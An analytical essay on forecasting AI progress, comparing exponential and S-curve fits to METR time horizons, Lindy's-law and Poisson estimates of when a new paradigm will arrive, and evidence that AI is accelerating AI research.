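Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR labels as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR draws a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, which fits with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

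Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling, while $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and the date of the inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve to METR's earlier data, and their inflection point lay far in the future.

The ceiling can be calculated from the inflection date, 6 June, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3 (released in April 2025), 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August). The curve must therefore have been at around 92 to 110 minutes on 6 June, which puts its ceiling at about 3.1 to 3.7 hours. (Kwa and colleagues' paper gives o3 110 minutes, which doesn't change the top of the range.) If the curve was right, GPT-5 had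 already reached about two-thirds of the longest horizon any model would ever have.

They also fitted the two-part model, which multiplies a base capability by a reasoning factor. With S-curves for both parts, the fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of short polynomial pieces) in place of the S-curves, and compared the fits by average squared error. The errors have no stated unit, but their size suggests minutes squared, so the last column gives their square roots as a typical miss in minutes.

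| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Successes and failures on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

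The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table. But it is also the only curve that was fitted to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

### Minutes or logarithms

Is it worse for a fitted curve to put GPT-2's time horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2, or to put GPT-5's 10% too high?

| Mistake | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms (base 10) |
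|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 ten times too high | 0.09 | 1 |
| GPT-5 10% too high | 188 | 0.0017 |

A fit in minutes counts the small error on GPT-5 about 2,000 times as much as the huge error on GPT-2, while a fit in logarithms counts the GPT-2 error almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and even huge errors in the first years of the record add little to its total error.

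The single S-curve seems to do this. A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 206 minutes must double roughly every 87 days early on to climb from o3's 92 minutes to GPT-5's 137 in the 113 days between them. Extended back to February 2019, the curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of around a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas METR's figure is 2 seconds. This error is enormous on a logarithmic scale, but it adds only about 0.001 to the sum of squared errors in minutes.

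The better scale depends on how the measurement errors behave. Least squares in minutes suits errors that are typically the same number of minutes for every model, but METR's errors are closer to proportional, which favours logarithms. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and an error of several hours would be absurd for GPT-2.

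The $R^2$ of 0.98 for METR's exponential fit is not good evidence against a plateau. The time horizons span about twelve doublings, so almost any rising trend explains most of the variation. If the newest model's horizon had been half what the line predicted, $R^2$ would have fallen by less than 0.01. A logarithmic fit gives the early models their proper weight, but their results can't show whether growth began to slow in 2025.

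### Why a closer fit proves little

A logistic curve can match an exponential arbitrarily closely if its ceiling and inflection point lie far enough beyond the data. So when both are fitted to the same data with the same error measure, the logistic curve can never fit worse. Its third parameter will also absorb some noise, even when the true trend is exponential. A fair comparison would at least include an exponential fitted to the values in minutes, which the table lacks.

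The last row of the table is odd for a similar reason. With its reasoning term set close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it could hardly do worse if both were fitted to the same target. Its error is more than eight times as large, but it was fitted to predict success on individual tasks, not minutes. The ranking therefore reflects what each model was fitted to predict as well as the shape of its curve.

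All of these errors are also in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve describes the models used to fit it. Ge and colleagues list this as a key limitation and say future data should decide which curve forecasts better.

### The next models

According to its update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours was already above the implied ceiling of 3.7 hours, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling. Faisal reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

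Here is the single S-curve beside an exponential that starts from GPT-5 and keeps METR's original doubling time of seven months:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Under 3.7 hours | Under 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 | 4.1 hours | 10 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

The figures in the bottom row aren't strictly comparable with the others because METR changed its tasks. But no plausible difference between task suites would explain the gap between 3.7 hours and 40, so the single S-curve is wrong.

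Astral Codex Ten gives Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" for predicting that the trend would bend just as they were analysing it. The criticism of the S-curve is fair, but the exponential forecast with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. It fell below the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, and by November it was too low by a factor of about four. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 41 hours, which is almost exactly right, but Kinniment and colleagues published that rate only in November 2026, after the data were in.

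Ge and colleagues present their curve as a way to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than as a firm forecast. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say that nobody can rule out either alternative from the data alone. They also acknowledge that their two-part model leaves out many sources of progress, such as changes in network design and data. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position* (2026), adds a call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. But its subtitle is "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and its abstract still says that the inflection point has already passed, which is a claim about the past that the caveats about forecasting don't cover.

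### What remains of the plateau argument

The two-part model is harder to reject, because it put the inflection point for reasoning on 6 June 2026, more than six months after its last data point. Its S-curves still imply a limit. The reasoning curve is at half its ceiling on that date, so the reasoning factor can at most double afterwards. Base capability passed its own halfway point in 2024, so it will less than double. Together they allow less than a fourfold increase over the level of June 2026, even if we use the actual level for that month instead of the model's prediction.

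At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons quadruple in a little over seven months. If the trend continues, models will exceed this limit around the middle of January 2027. This would be hard to test precisely, though, because METR warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The inflection point for base capability has very little support in the data. Only systems without reasoning show base capability on its own, and the last of these in the list of 15 is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or possibly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning. The fit places the inflection point a month after that October release, just as the direct evidence ends. From then on, the split between base capability and reasoning depends almost entirely on the assumption that both follow S-curves. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic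 published later are much better evidence, and they show pretraining improving again in 2026.

Ge and colleagues' more important point doesn't depend on any of these fits. If reasoning models kept growth going after 2024, then extending METR's line assumes that another advance will follow when reasoning levels off. New methods may be what keeps the line straight on a logarithmic plot, even though its equation has no term for them. Opus 4.6 doesn't refute this, because it could have passed 3.7 hours either because there was never a ceiling there or because developers found something that raised it. The horizons alone can't show which explanation is right.

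### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI used a stricter test in April 2026. For each of four capability measures, it fitted eight curve shapes to the early data and checked their predictions against later models. It then refitted the curves with one more observation at a time until the data ran out. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit's data ended. Because the test is out-of-sample, an extra parameter helps only if it improves the predictions.

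The shapes ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. The overall result held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test couldn't determine the exact rate of growth.

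None of the eight shapes the study fitted is an S-curve. Six can only run straight or accelerate, so only the other two, a pair of lines and a line with a break, could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but it wasn't designed to look for a ceiling.

The two-line fit also uses data that a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time. In January 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to, and no one could have worked out from the first line when the second would start or how steep it would be. The result supports the descriptive claim that a change of method changed the pace, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change by fitting curves.

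### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Extrapolating an exponential also requires choosing a rate, and even well-informed forecasters can get that wrong. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

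Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours the following month. The median forecast would then be right only if horizons doubled just once more in the remaining ten months, well below their average pace since 2019. On 5 March Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". In November METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, which was at the edge of what Cotra had considered likely.

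Cotra's median forecast was based on a doubling time of nearly six months, which mistakenly gave the long record more weight than the recent one. Forecasters can't determine from the curve alone how far back to look. Short trends are noisy, so favoring the long record is often sensible, but if a new method has just changed the rate, most of that record comes from a process that no longer exists.

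### Why ceilings are hard to estimate early

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost the same as

$$f(t) \approx K e^{r(t - t_0)} = \left(K e^{-r t_0}\right) e^{rt}$$

The ceiling $K$ and the inflection date $t_0$ appear only inside the bracket, so early data can determine the bracket's value but not $K$ or $t_0$ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ceiling of 100 hours reached in one year and a ceiling of 1,600 hours reached about 14 months later would look the same today if today's horizons were far below both.

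In practice, noise hides the small difference between such curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements would contain no information about the ceiling. An ordinary logistic fit would still produce an estimate, but only because it assumes that growth slows gradually from the start.

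These estimates tend to place the inflection point too early. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They found the same pattern in decades of forecasts that oil production was about to peak. Ge and colleagues' two main dates also fit this pattern, since one is about five months before their last data point and the other is about six months after it.

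*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, measures the bias. Wagenvoort simulated logistic curves with a known ceiling, 10,000 times for each stage of growth, and fitted a curve to 50 observations each time. The simulated noise was mild, well below Wagenvoort's estimates for real data on solar power and electric vehicles. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and the median estimate of the time to the inflection point was seven years, when the true figure was about ten. The bias mostly disappeared once the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout, which helps explain why researchers can agree on METR's doubling time and still disagree about where it leads.

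Fitting in raw units made estimates of the ceiling far less stable. When the fit used the scale that matched the noise, the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true ceiling. With least squares on the raw values, which Ge and colleagues used for their single S-curve, the range was 0.2 to 20 times. The thesis tested ideal logistic curves with regular yearly data. METR's record is shorter and messier, so these exact figures don't apply to it.

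The bias doesn't show that every fitted plateau is false. If GPT-5 had been two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, Ge and colleagues would have had enough of the curve for a decent estimate. But the same data also fit an earlier part of a much higher curve, and we now know that this second reading was closer. Even if progress had stopped at 40 hours in November 2026, GPT-5 would have been at less than 6% of the ceiling, a range where Wagenvoort found some of the worst underestimates.

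The same uncertainty applies to the current trend. The lower end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval is 45% below the central estimate, and a logistic curve doesn't fall that far below the matching exponential until it reaches 45% of its ceiling. An estimate for a single model with that much error couldn't reveal a slowdown before then. Combining estimates for several models would reveal it sooner, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a logistic curve takes only about 15 months to go from 5% of its ceiling to 50%. If the ceiling were 20 times higher than today's horizons, with an inflection point early in 2028, there would be almost no sign of it in METR's data now.

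A forecaster can do better by using information from outside the curve. One way is to identify what will cause the slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), for example, predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. Wagenvoort instead uses 120 technologies that had already finished growing to estimate what a typical S-curve looks like. Using these technologies makes the forecasts better calibrated, but not precise. The median forecast for global solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. AI has no comparable set of completed paradigms, and it isn't clear that even pretraining is complete.

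## Can the arrival of the next paradigm be forecast?

The dates of past advances give only a rough idea of when the next paradigm will arrive. Scott Alexander's method gives a 25% chance that an advance as important as the transformer will come within three years. But it also gives slightly better than even odds that the present trend will end first.

### Alexander's Lindy estimates

Lindy's law, in the form that Alexander uses, gives the chance that something which has lasted $a$ years will last at least another $t$ years:

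$$P = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

When $t = a$ the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the process will last as long again. (Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite, because a few processes last extremely long.)

In the first of the two essays on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. That gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of ending before then.

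The second Astral Codex Ten essay applies the law to the wait for a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is another nine years. The chance that it arrives within $t$ years is $t/(9+t)$, which reaches 25% at three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and the chance reaches 25% at a little over five years.

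A 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years is a good answer to people who think that needing one puts general AI far away. But it isn't enough to support the predictive claim, which requires a successor to be ready at about the time LLMs level off, if they do.

### Which comes first?

Alexander doesn't combine the two estimates, but the calculation is short. Suppose for now that the two waits are independent. For the trend to end first, it must end at some time $x$, and the new advance must not have arrived by then:

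$$\int_0^\infty \frac{7}{(7+x)^2}\cdot\frac{9}{9+x}\,dx \;=\; \frac{9}{2}-\frac{63}{4}\ln\frac{9}{7}\;\approx\;0.54$$

The first fraction is the probability density for the trend ending at time $x$, and the second is the chance that the advance is still to come. The same integral for other sizes of advance gives:

| Most recent advance of this size | Age | 25% chance of another within | Chance that the trend ends first |
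|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 8 months | 30% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 54% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 63% |

The 54% contains very little information about AI. The answer is exactly 50% whenever the two ages are equal, and it is slightly higher here only because nine is more than seven. Alexander says one could also date the trend from 2017, which would give 50%.

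The length of the gap is more worrying. There is a 39% chance that the trend ends before the advance arrives and that the advance then takes more than five further years. So when the trend ends first, the gap is longer than five years in nearly three-quarters of cases.

The integral also makes sense only if "the trend," with its seven-year record, means the scaling of LLMs. Overall AI progress has already continued through the change from pretraining to reasoning models. Its seven-year record therefore includes gains from a new method, and a forecast based on that record already accounts for more gains of the same kind.

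Alexander would reject the assumption of independence, because he expects AI companies to search much harder once scaling stalls. We can work out how much harder they would have to search. Under Lindy's law the chance of a transformer-sized advance is currently about one in nine per year. If LLMs stalled today and companies were to have an even chance of finding a successor within three months, that rate would have to jump by a factor $k$, where

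$$\left(\frac{9}{9.25}\right)^k = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad k \approx 25$$

An even chance of the next paradigm arriving within a year would require a roughly sevenfold jump. A 25-fold jump is possible if companies now put almost no effort into alternatives, or if one of their existing proposals is good enough and only needs testing. Alexander assumes something close to both of these conditions.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They think paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to hitting a ceiling, but they also describe a large research community that is already "frantically working" on what today's models lack, often with the largest models. Companies that are already making this effort can add less to it if progress stalls. A stall could even reduce the effort if it frightened the investors who fund it.

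### When is Lindy's law a good guide?

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in *Nature* in 1993. He argued that if you come across something at no special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime, so there is an even chance that more than half of that lifetime is still to come. Alexander makes the same argument with a geyser. If you read on a sign that it last erupted ten minutes ago, and you know nothing else about geysers, you should guess that the next eruption is about ten minutes away.

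*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this argument works only for someone who doesn't know the age of what they are observing. Suppose every paradigm lasts exactly ten years. Someone who meets one without knowing its age has an even chance of finding it in its first half. But someone who learns that it is seven years old knows that it will last three more, while Gott's rule gives a 70% chance that it will last longer than that. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on how long paradigms usually last, which we can't learn from the argument about special moments.

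Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917 when Gott applied the rule to them in 1996. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of 30 teams has an equal chance every year, the figure is 26%. The White Sox did win in 2005. One title isn't enough to tell which figure was better, but the second at least takes into account how many teams compete each year.

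Caves would allow Lindy's law only for a phenomenon with no identifiable time scale. Alexander sets a similar condition, recommending the law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and would prefer a model of the process. LLM scaling has time scales, such as how quickly companies can build data centres and how long the supply of good text will last, but it is much harder to name one for a new paradigm. Lindy's law is therefore easier to defend for predicting when the next paradigm will arrive than for predicting when the scaling trend will end.

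Even then, the law doesn't give a single probability. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, uses a more general version in which the probability of a lifetime $L$ is proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$. Alexander uses the usual value, $\alpha = 2$, which gives a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. The chance is 12% with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 40% with $\alpha = 3$. Alexander says he doesn't know what the distribution would mean for AI.

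In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment*, Caves expresses Gott's rule as a death rate of $1/T$ at age $T$. If the rule is applied to waiting for an advance, the chance of one arriving in a given year falls as the wait gets longer. After 18 years without an advance comparable to the transformer, that chance would be half what it was after nine. This is reasonable if a long wait is mainly a sign that the problem is hard, but the chance should rise with time if researchers are steadily solving parts of the problem.

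### Counting past advances

Between those two possibilities is a constant rate. In a Poisson model, advances arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, however long ago the last one came. The chance that none arrives for $t$ years is

$$P(\text{none in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

To use it, we have to decide what counts as an advance. Here are the results for Alexander's list of landmarks and some variations on it, counting up to 2026:

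| Advances counted | Rate per year | None for 2 years | None for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All landmarks after 1967 | 4 in 59 years: 0.07 | 87% | 71% |
| All landmarks after 2010 | 3 in 16 years: 0.19 | 69% | 39% |
| Only the transformer, after 2010 | 1 in 16 years: 0.06 | 88% | 73% |
| A finer list, with twice as many landmarks after 2010 | 6 in 16 years: 0.38 | 47% | 15% |

(Each count leaves out the landmark that starts the period, because including it would inflate the rate.)

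The chance of a five-year gap could be 15% using the finer list of advances or 73% using the coarser one. But the advances on the finer list are smaller, and the overall growth rate depends on their size as well as their spacing. Someone who uses the finer list to show that paradigms come often can't also assume that each is as big as the transformer.

Even if everyone agreed on the list in the second row, the arrival rate would still be uncertain. Three arrivals in 16 years are consistent with any rate from about 0.04 to 0.55 a year (a 95% confidence interval), so the chance of going five years without a new paradigm could be between 6% and 82%.

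Lindy's law and the Poisson model are more closely related than they look. Suppose a forecaster believes in a constant rate but has no idea even of its order of magnitude, and then sees $n$ arrivals in $a$ years. With the usual mathematical expression of that ignorance, the chance of no arrival in the next $t$ years works out as

$$\left(\frac{a}{a+t}\right)^n$$

With $n = 1$ this is Alexander's formula, so his estimate is what a constant-rate model gives when fitted to a single arrival. Using all three landmarks after 2010 gives a 44% chance of a five-year gap, compared with 64% from the transformer's age alone. The extra landmarks would be an advantage if the rate had stayed the same since 2010, but AI research has grown enormously since then.

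### Harder ideas and more researchers

Alexander treats the Lindy estimates as an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing so quickly. Whether this shortens the wait depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, several recent models of AI improving itself start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which describes the race between growing research effort and harder ideas:

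$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$ (not the arrival rate above) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing $\dot{A}$ by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$.

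With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of technology makes the same percentage growth 1.41 times harder to achieve. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, 41% more of them are enough to make up for this. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the number of researchers has to double.

This gives some support to Alexander's view that the time between advances stays roughly constant. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, technology settles into exponential growth too. When technology runs ahead of the workforce, new ideas get harder to find and growth slows until the workforce catches up. But if the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow even with more people at work than ever before.

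Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In one of their examples, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Ideas may be getting harder to find, but this apparently hasn't cancelled the gains from more research.

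However, this evidence is mostly about efficiency, and Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Twice as many researchers might produce nearly twice as many incremental changes without finding a successor to LLMs any sooner. We can't use Jones's equation to check this, because it models the production of ideas as continuous.

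### AI as a researcher

AI systems could keep research effort growing once companies run out of people to hire. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that this has begun. EconoTimes reports that METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

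METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Estimates of how much AI helps get smaller as they get closer to actual progress:

| What someone measured or estimated | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Highest staff guesses in informal polls at Anthropic | 12 |
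| Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress (Cotra) | About 10 |
| Code per engineer per day | 8 |
| Progress of Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 |
| The same calculation with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The last figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

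Cotra explains why a large increase in research labour speeds up progress much less. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so doubling its pace through methods alone requires them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up to about ten times, and it has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

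Before METR's report, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain progress by itself. The predictive claim requires less, because companies are also adding people and computing power. AI only has to make up for any decline in what those contribute.

If new paradigms also arrived 1.9 times as fast, the chance of a five-year gap in the second row of the table of landmarks would fall from 39% to 17%. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI may be helping researchers much more with improving LLMs than with replacing them.

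If AI speeds up work on LLMs more than the search for a successor, a gap between paradigms becomes more likely, because LLMs reach their ceiling sooner. Suppose LLMs reach their ceiling at an average rate $\mu$ and a successor arrives at rate $\lambda$, with both rates constant and the two events independent. The chance that the ceiling comes first is $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. If the two rates are equal, that chance is 50%, and it stays there if AI speeds up both by the same factor. If AI speeds up only the work on LLMs, by a factor of 1.9, the chance rises to 66%.

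Anthropic has the information that would help separate these cases, but outsiders don't. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions in METR's report covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The speed-up also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If experts can misjudge the pace of research by that much within a year, a forecast of what research will discover over five years deserves very little confidence.

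### Candidates for the next paradigm

Another approach is to look at methods that already exist. Genewein and colleagues distinguish paradigm shifts from "evolutions" of the present paradigm, such as continual learning, much larger working memories and better training for agents that act in the world. They mention brain-like hardware and RL-based pretraining as possible shifts, and call predicting such shifts "near impossible".

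The stacked S-curve argument may not need a true shift. RL on checkable tasks was an evolution in their sense, since developers applied it to existing LLMs, and it still changed the pace of progress. Evolutions, which are easier to forecast, may be enough to sustain the argument, at least for the next S-curve.

Continual learning is the most discussed candidate in the comments under Alexander's second essay on Astral Codex Ten. Today's models stop learning when training ends because developers release them with their parameters frozen. A continual learner would keep improving from its own work, as a new employee does. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows.

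One commenter suspects the real obstacle to continual learning is economic. Companies replace their models every few months, so whatever a customer's copy had learned on the job would be lost at the next upgrade. If that is right, companies could turn to continual learning fairly quickly once upgrades stopped bringing much improvement, as Alexander expects. Another commenter cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that further training can turn an LLM into a real continual learner. If he is right, a successor would have to start from scratch, without the head start that reasoning models got from existing LLMs. These are only readers' comments, but the forecast depends on whether the obstacle is economic or technical.

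A measured scaling curve would be much better evidence than either opinion. It would show how a method's performance rises over several tenfold increases in computing power, and so whether the method is likely to keep working at full scale. OpenAI published such curves for o1 on the day it announced the model, when the new paradigm had already arrived, though its own researchers must have seen them earlier.

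Among the candidates that Genewein and colleagues discuss, large groups of cooperating AI agents come closest to having such a curve. They cite studies of how adding agents trades speed against total cost, and the results depend on how well the agents can divide the task. For continual learning and world models, they give reasons to expect benefits but no measured returns to scale. A company may well have better evidence that it hasn't published, so an outsider could easily get only a few weeks' warning.

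A world model is an internal model of how an environment works, which an AI can use to predict the results of its actions. Yann LeCun has argued for years that LLMs lack world models. In his view, text leaves out most of what animals learn by watching and acting, and predicting every detail of a video is hopeless because most details are unpredictable. He proposes systems that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm. This shows that the idea works for some physical tasks, but not that it could replace LLMs in programming or mathematics.

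Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do and that more scale alone won't fix this.

Recent results don't settle whether Sutskever is right. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among what AI has now produced, so LLMs were clearly not close to their limits in 2025. But those models had read far more than a person could in a lifetime, and Sutskever objects that they need so much text.

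Both men now run companies that pursue alternatives, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their companies are also searching for a successor while LLMs are still improving, whereas Alexander pictured companies waiting until they hit a wall. Starting early makes it more likely that a tested method will be ready in time. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years. If LLMs levelled off in 2028 and the next paradigm depended on such a system, there would be a gap of about two years even at the early end of that range.

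## Is the argument unfalsifiable?

No observation can refute the claim that a new paradigm will keep AI progress going unless someone says when the paradigm will come and how much it will add. Most versions leave out at least one of these. Critics also complain that people recognise paradigms only in hindsight. This is only partly true of reasoning models, the one recent case, because several researchers had named the main ingredients before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

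### What the critics object to

*Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024) describes how quickly the AI industry changed its story. Until that autumn, its leaders had said that bigger models would keep getting better. Soon after the first reports that the next models were disappointing, the industry's focus shifted to inference compute. The essay suggests that o1 helped companies save face by giving them something else to scale.

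Others named the new paradigm later still. According to Newport's New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a new scaling law" that autumn. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks as the new major stage of training. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries is also retrospective, and it includes no method that seemed to be the next paradigm but wasn't. Narayanan and colleagues recall one such method, the RL that researchers used to master Atari games about ten years ago. Many hoped it would lead to general intelligence, but the techniques didn't work outside narrow domains.

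Another complaint is that forecasts come without a date or a size. Narayanan and colleagues call the industry's predictions "conveniently vague". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, for example, accuses people of "laundering the prestige" of pretraining to justify optimism about RL. In pretraining, loss falls along a regular curve over many tenfold increases in compute, so a company can estimate how much the next increase will lower it. He sees no well-fitted public trend of this kind for RL. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that large-scale RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, but this gives only the direction of the curve and not its slope. Even a method close to its ceiling could fit that description. Khatri and colleagues did fit curves to RL in 2025, but mostly for a small model, and their curves level off at a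 ceiling.

Matt Runchey, who writes on Substack, is more concerned with what happens when a forecast goes wrong. Runchey's essay *Contra Scott Alexander on Sigmoids* (May 2026) ended by asking why so few people demand models with failure conditions set in advance. The sequel, *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, objects that METR commits to an exponential and a doubling time, but not to any result that would make it give up the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time. The stacked S-curve argument leaves even more room for adjustment, because if time horizons stopped growing for three years, a supporter could say that the next curve was late.

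Optimists and pessimists can also defend their predictions by switching to a measure on which they were right. Narayanan and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree even about whether progress has already slowed, because the answer depends so much on how one measures capability. Lewis suspects that a flaw shared by METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index could explain the 2024 speed-up on both. Dwarkesh Patel observes that models keep getting more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate pessimists predict.

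### What a claim has to rule out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is more informative the more possible observations it rules out. By this standard, the claim that a new paradigm will arrive some day is almost uninformative, because it could be confirmed but never refuted, however long we waited. The claim that a new paradigm will restore the old growth rate within two years of any plateau is much more informative, because a three-year plateau would refute it.

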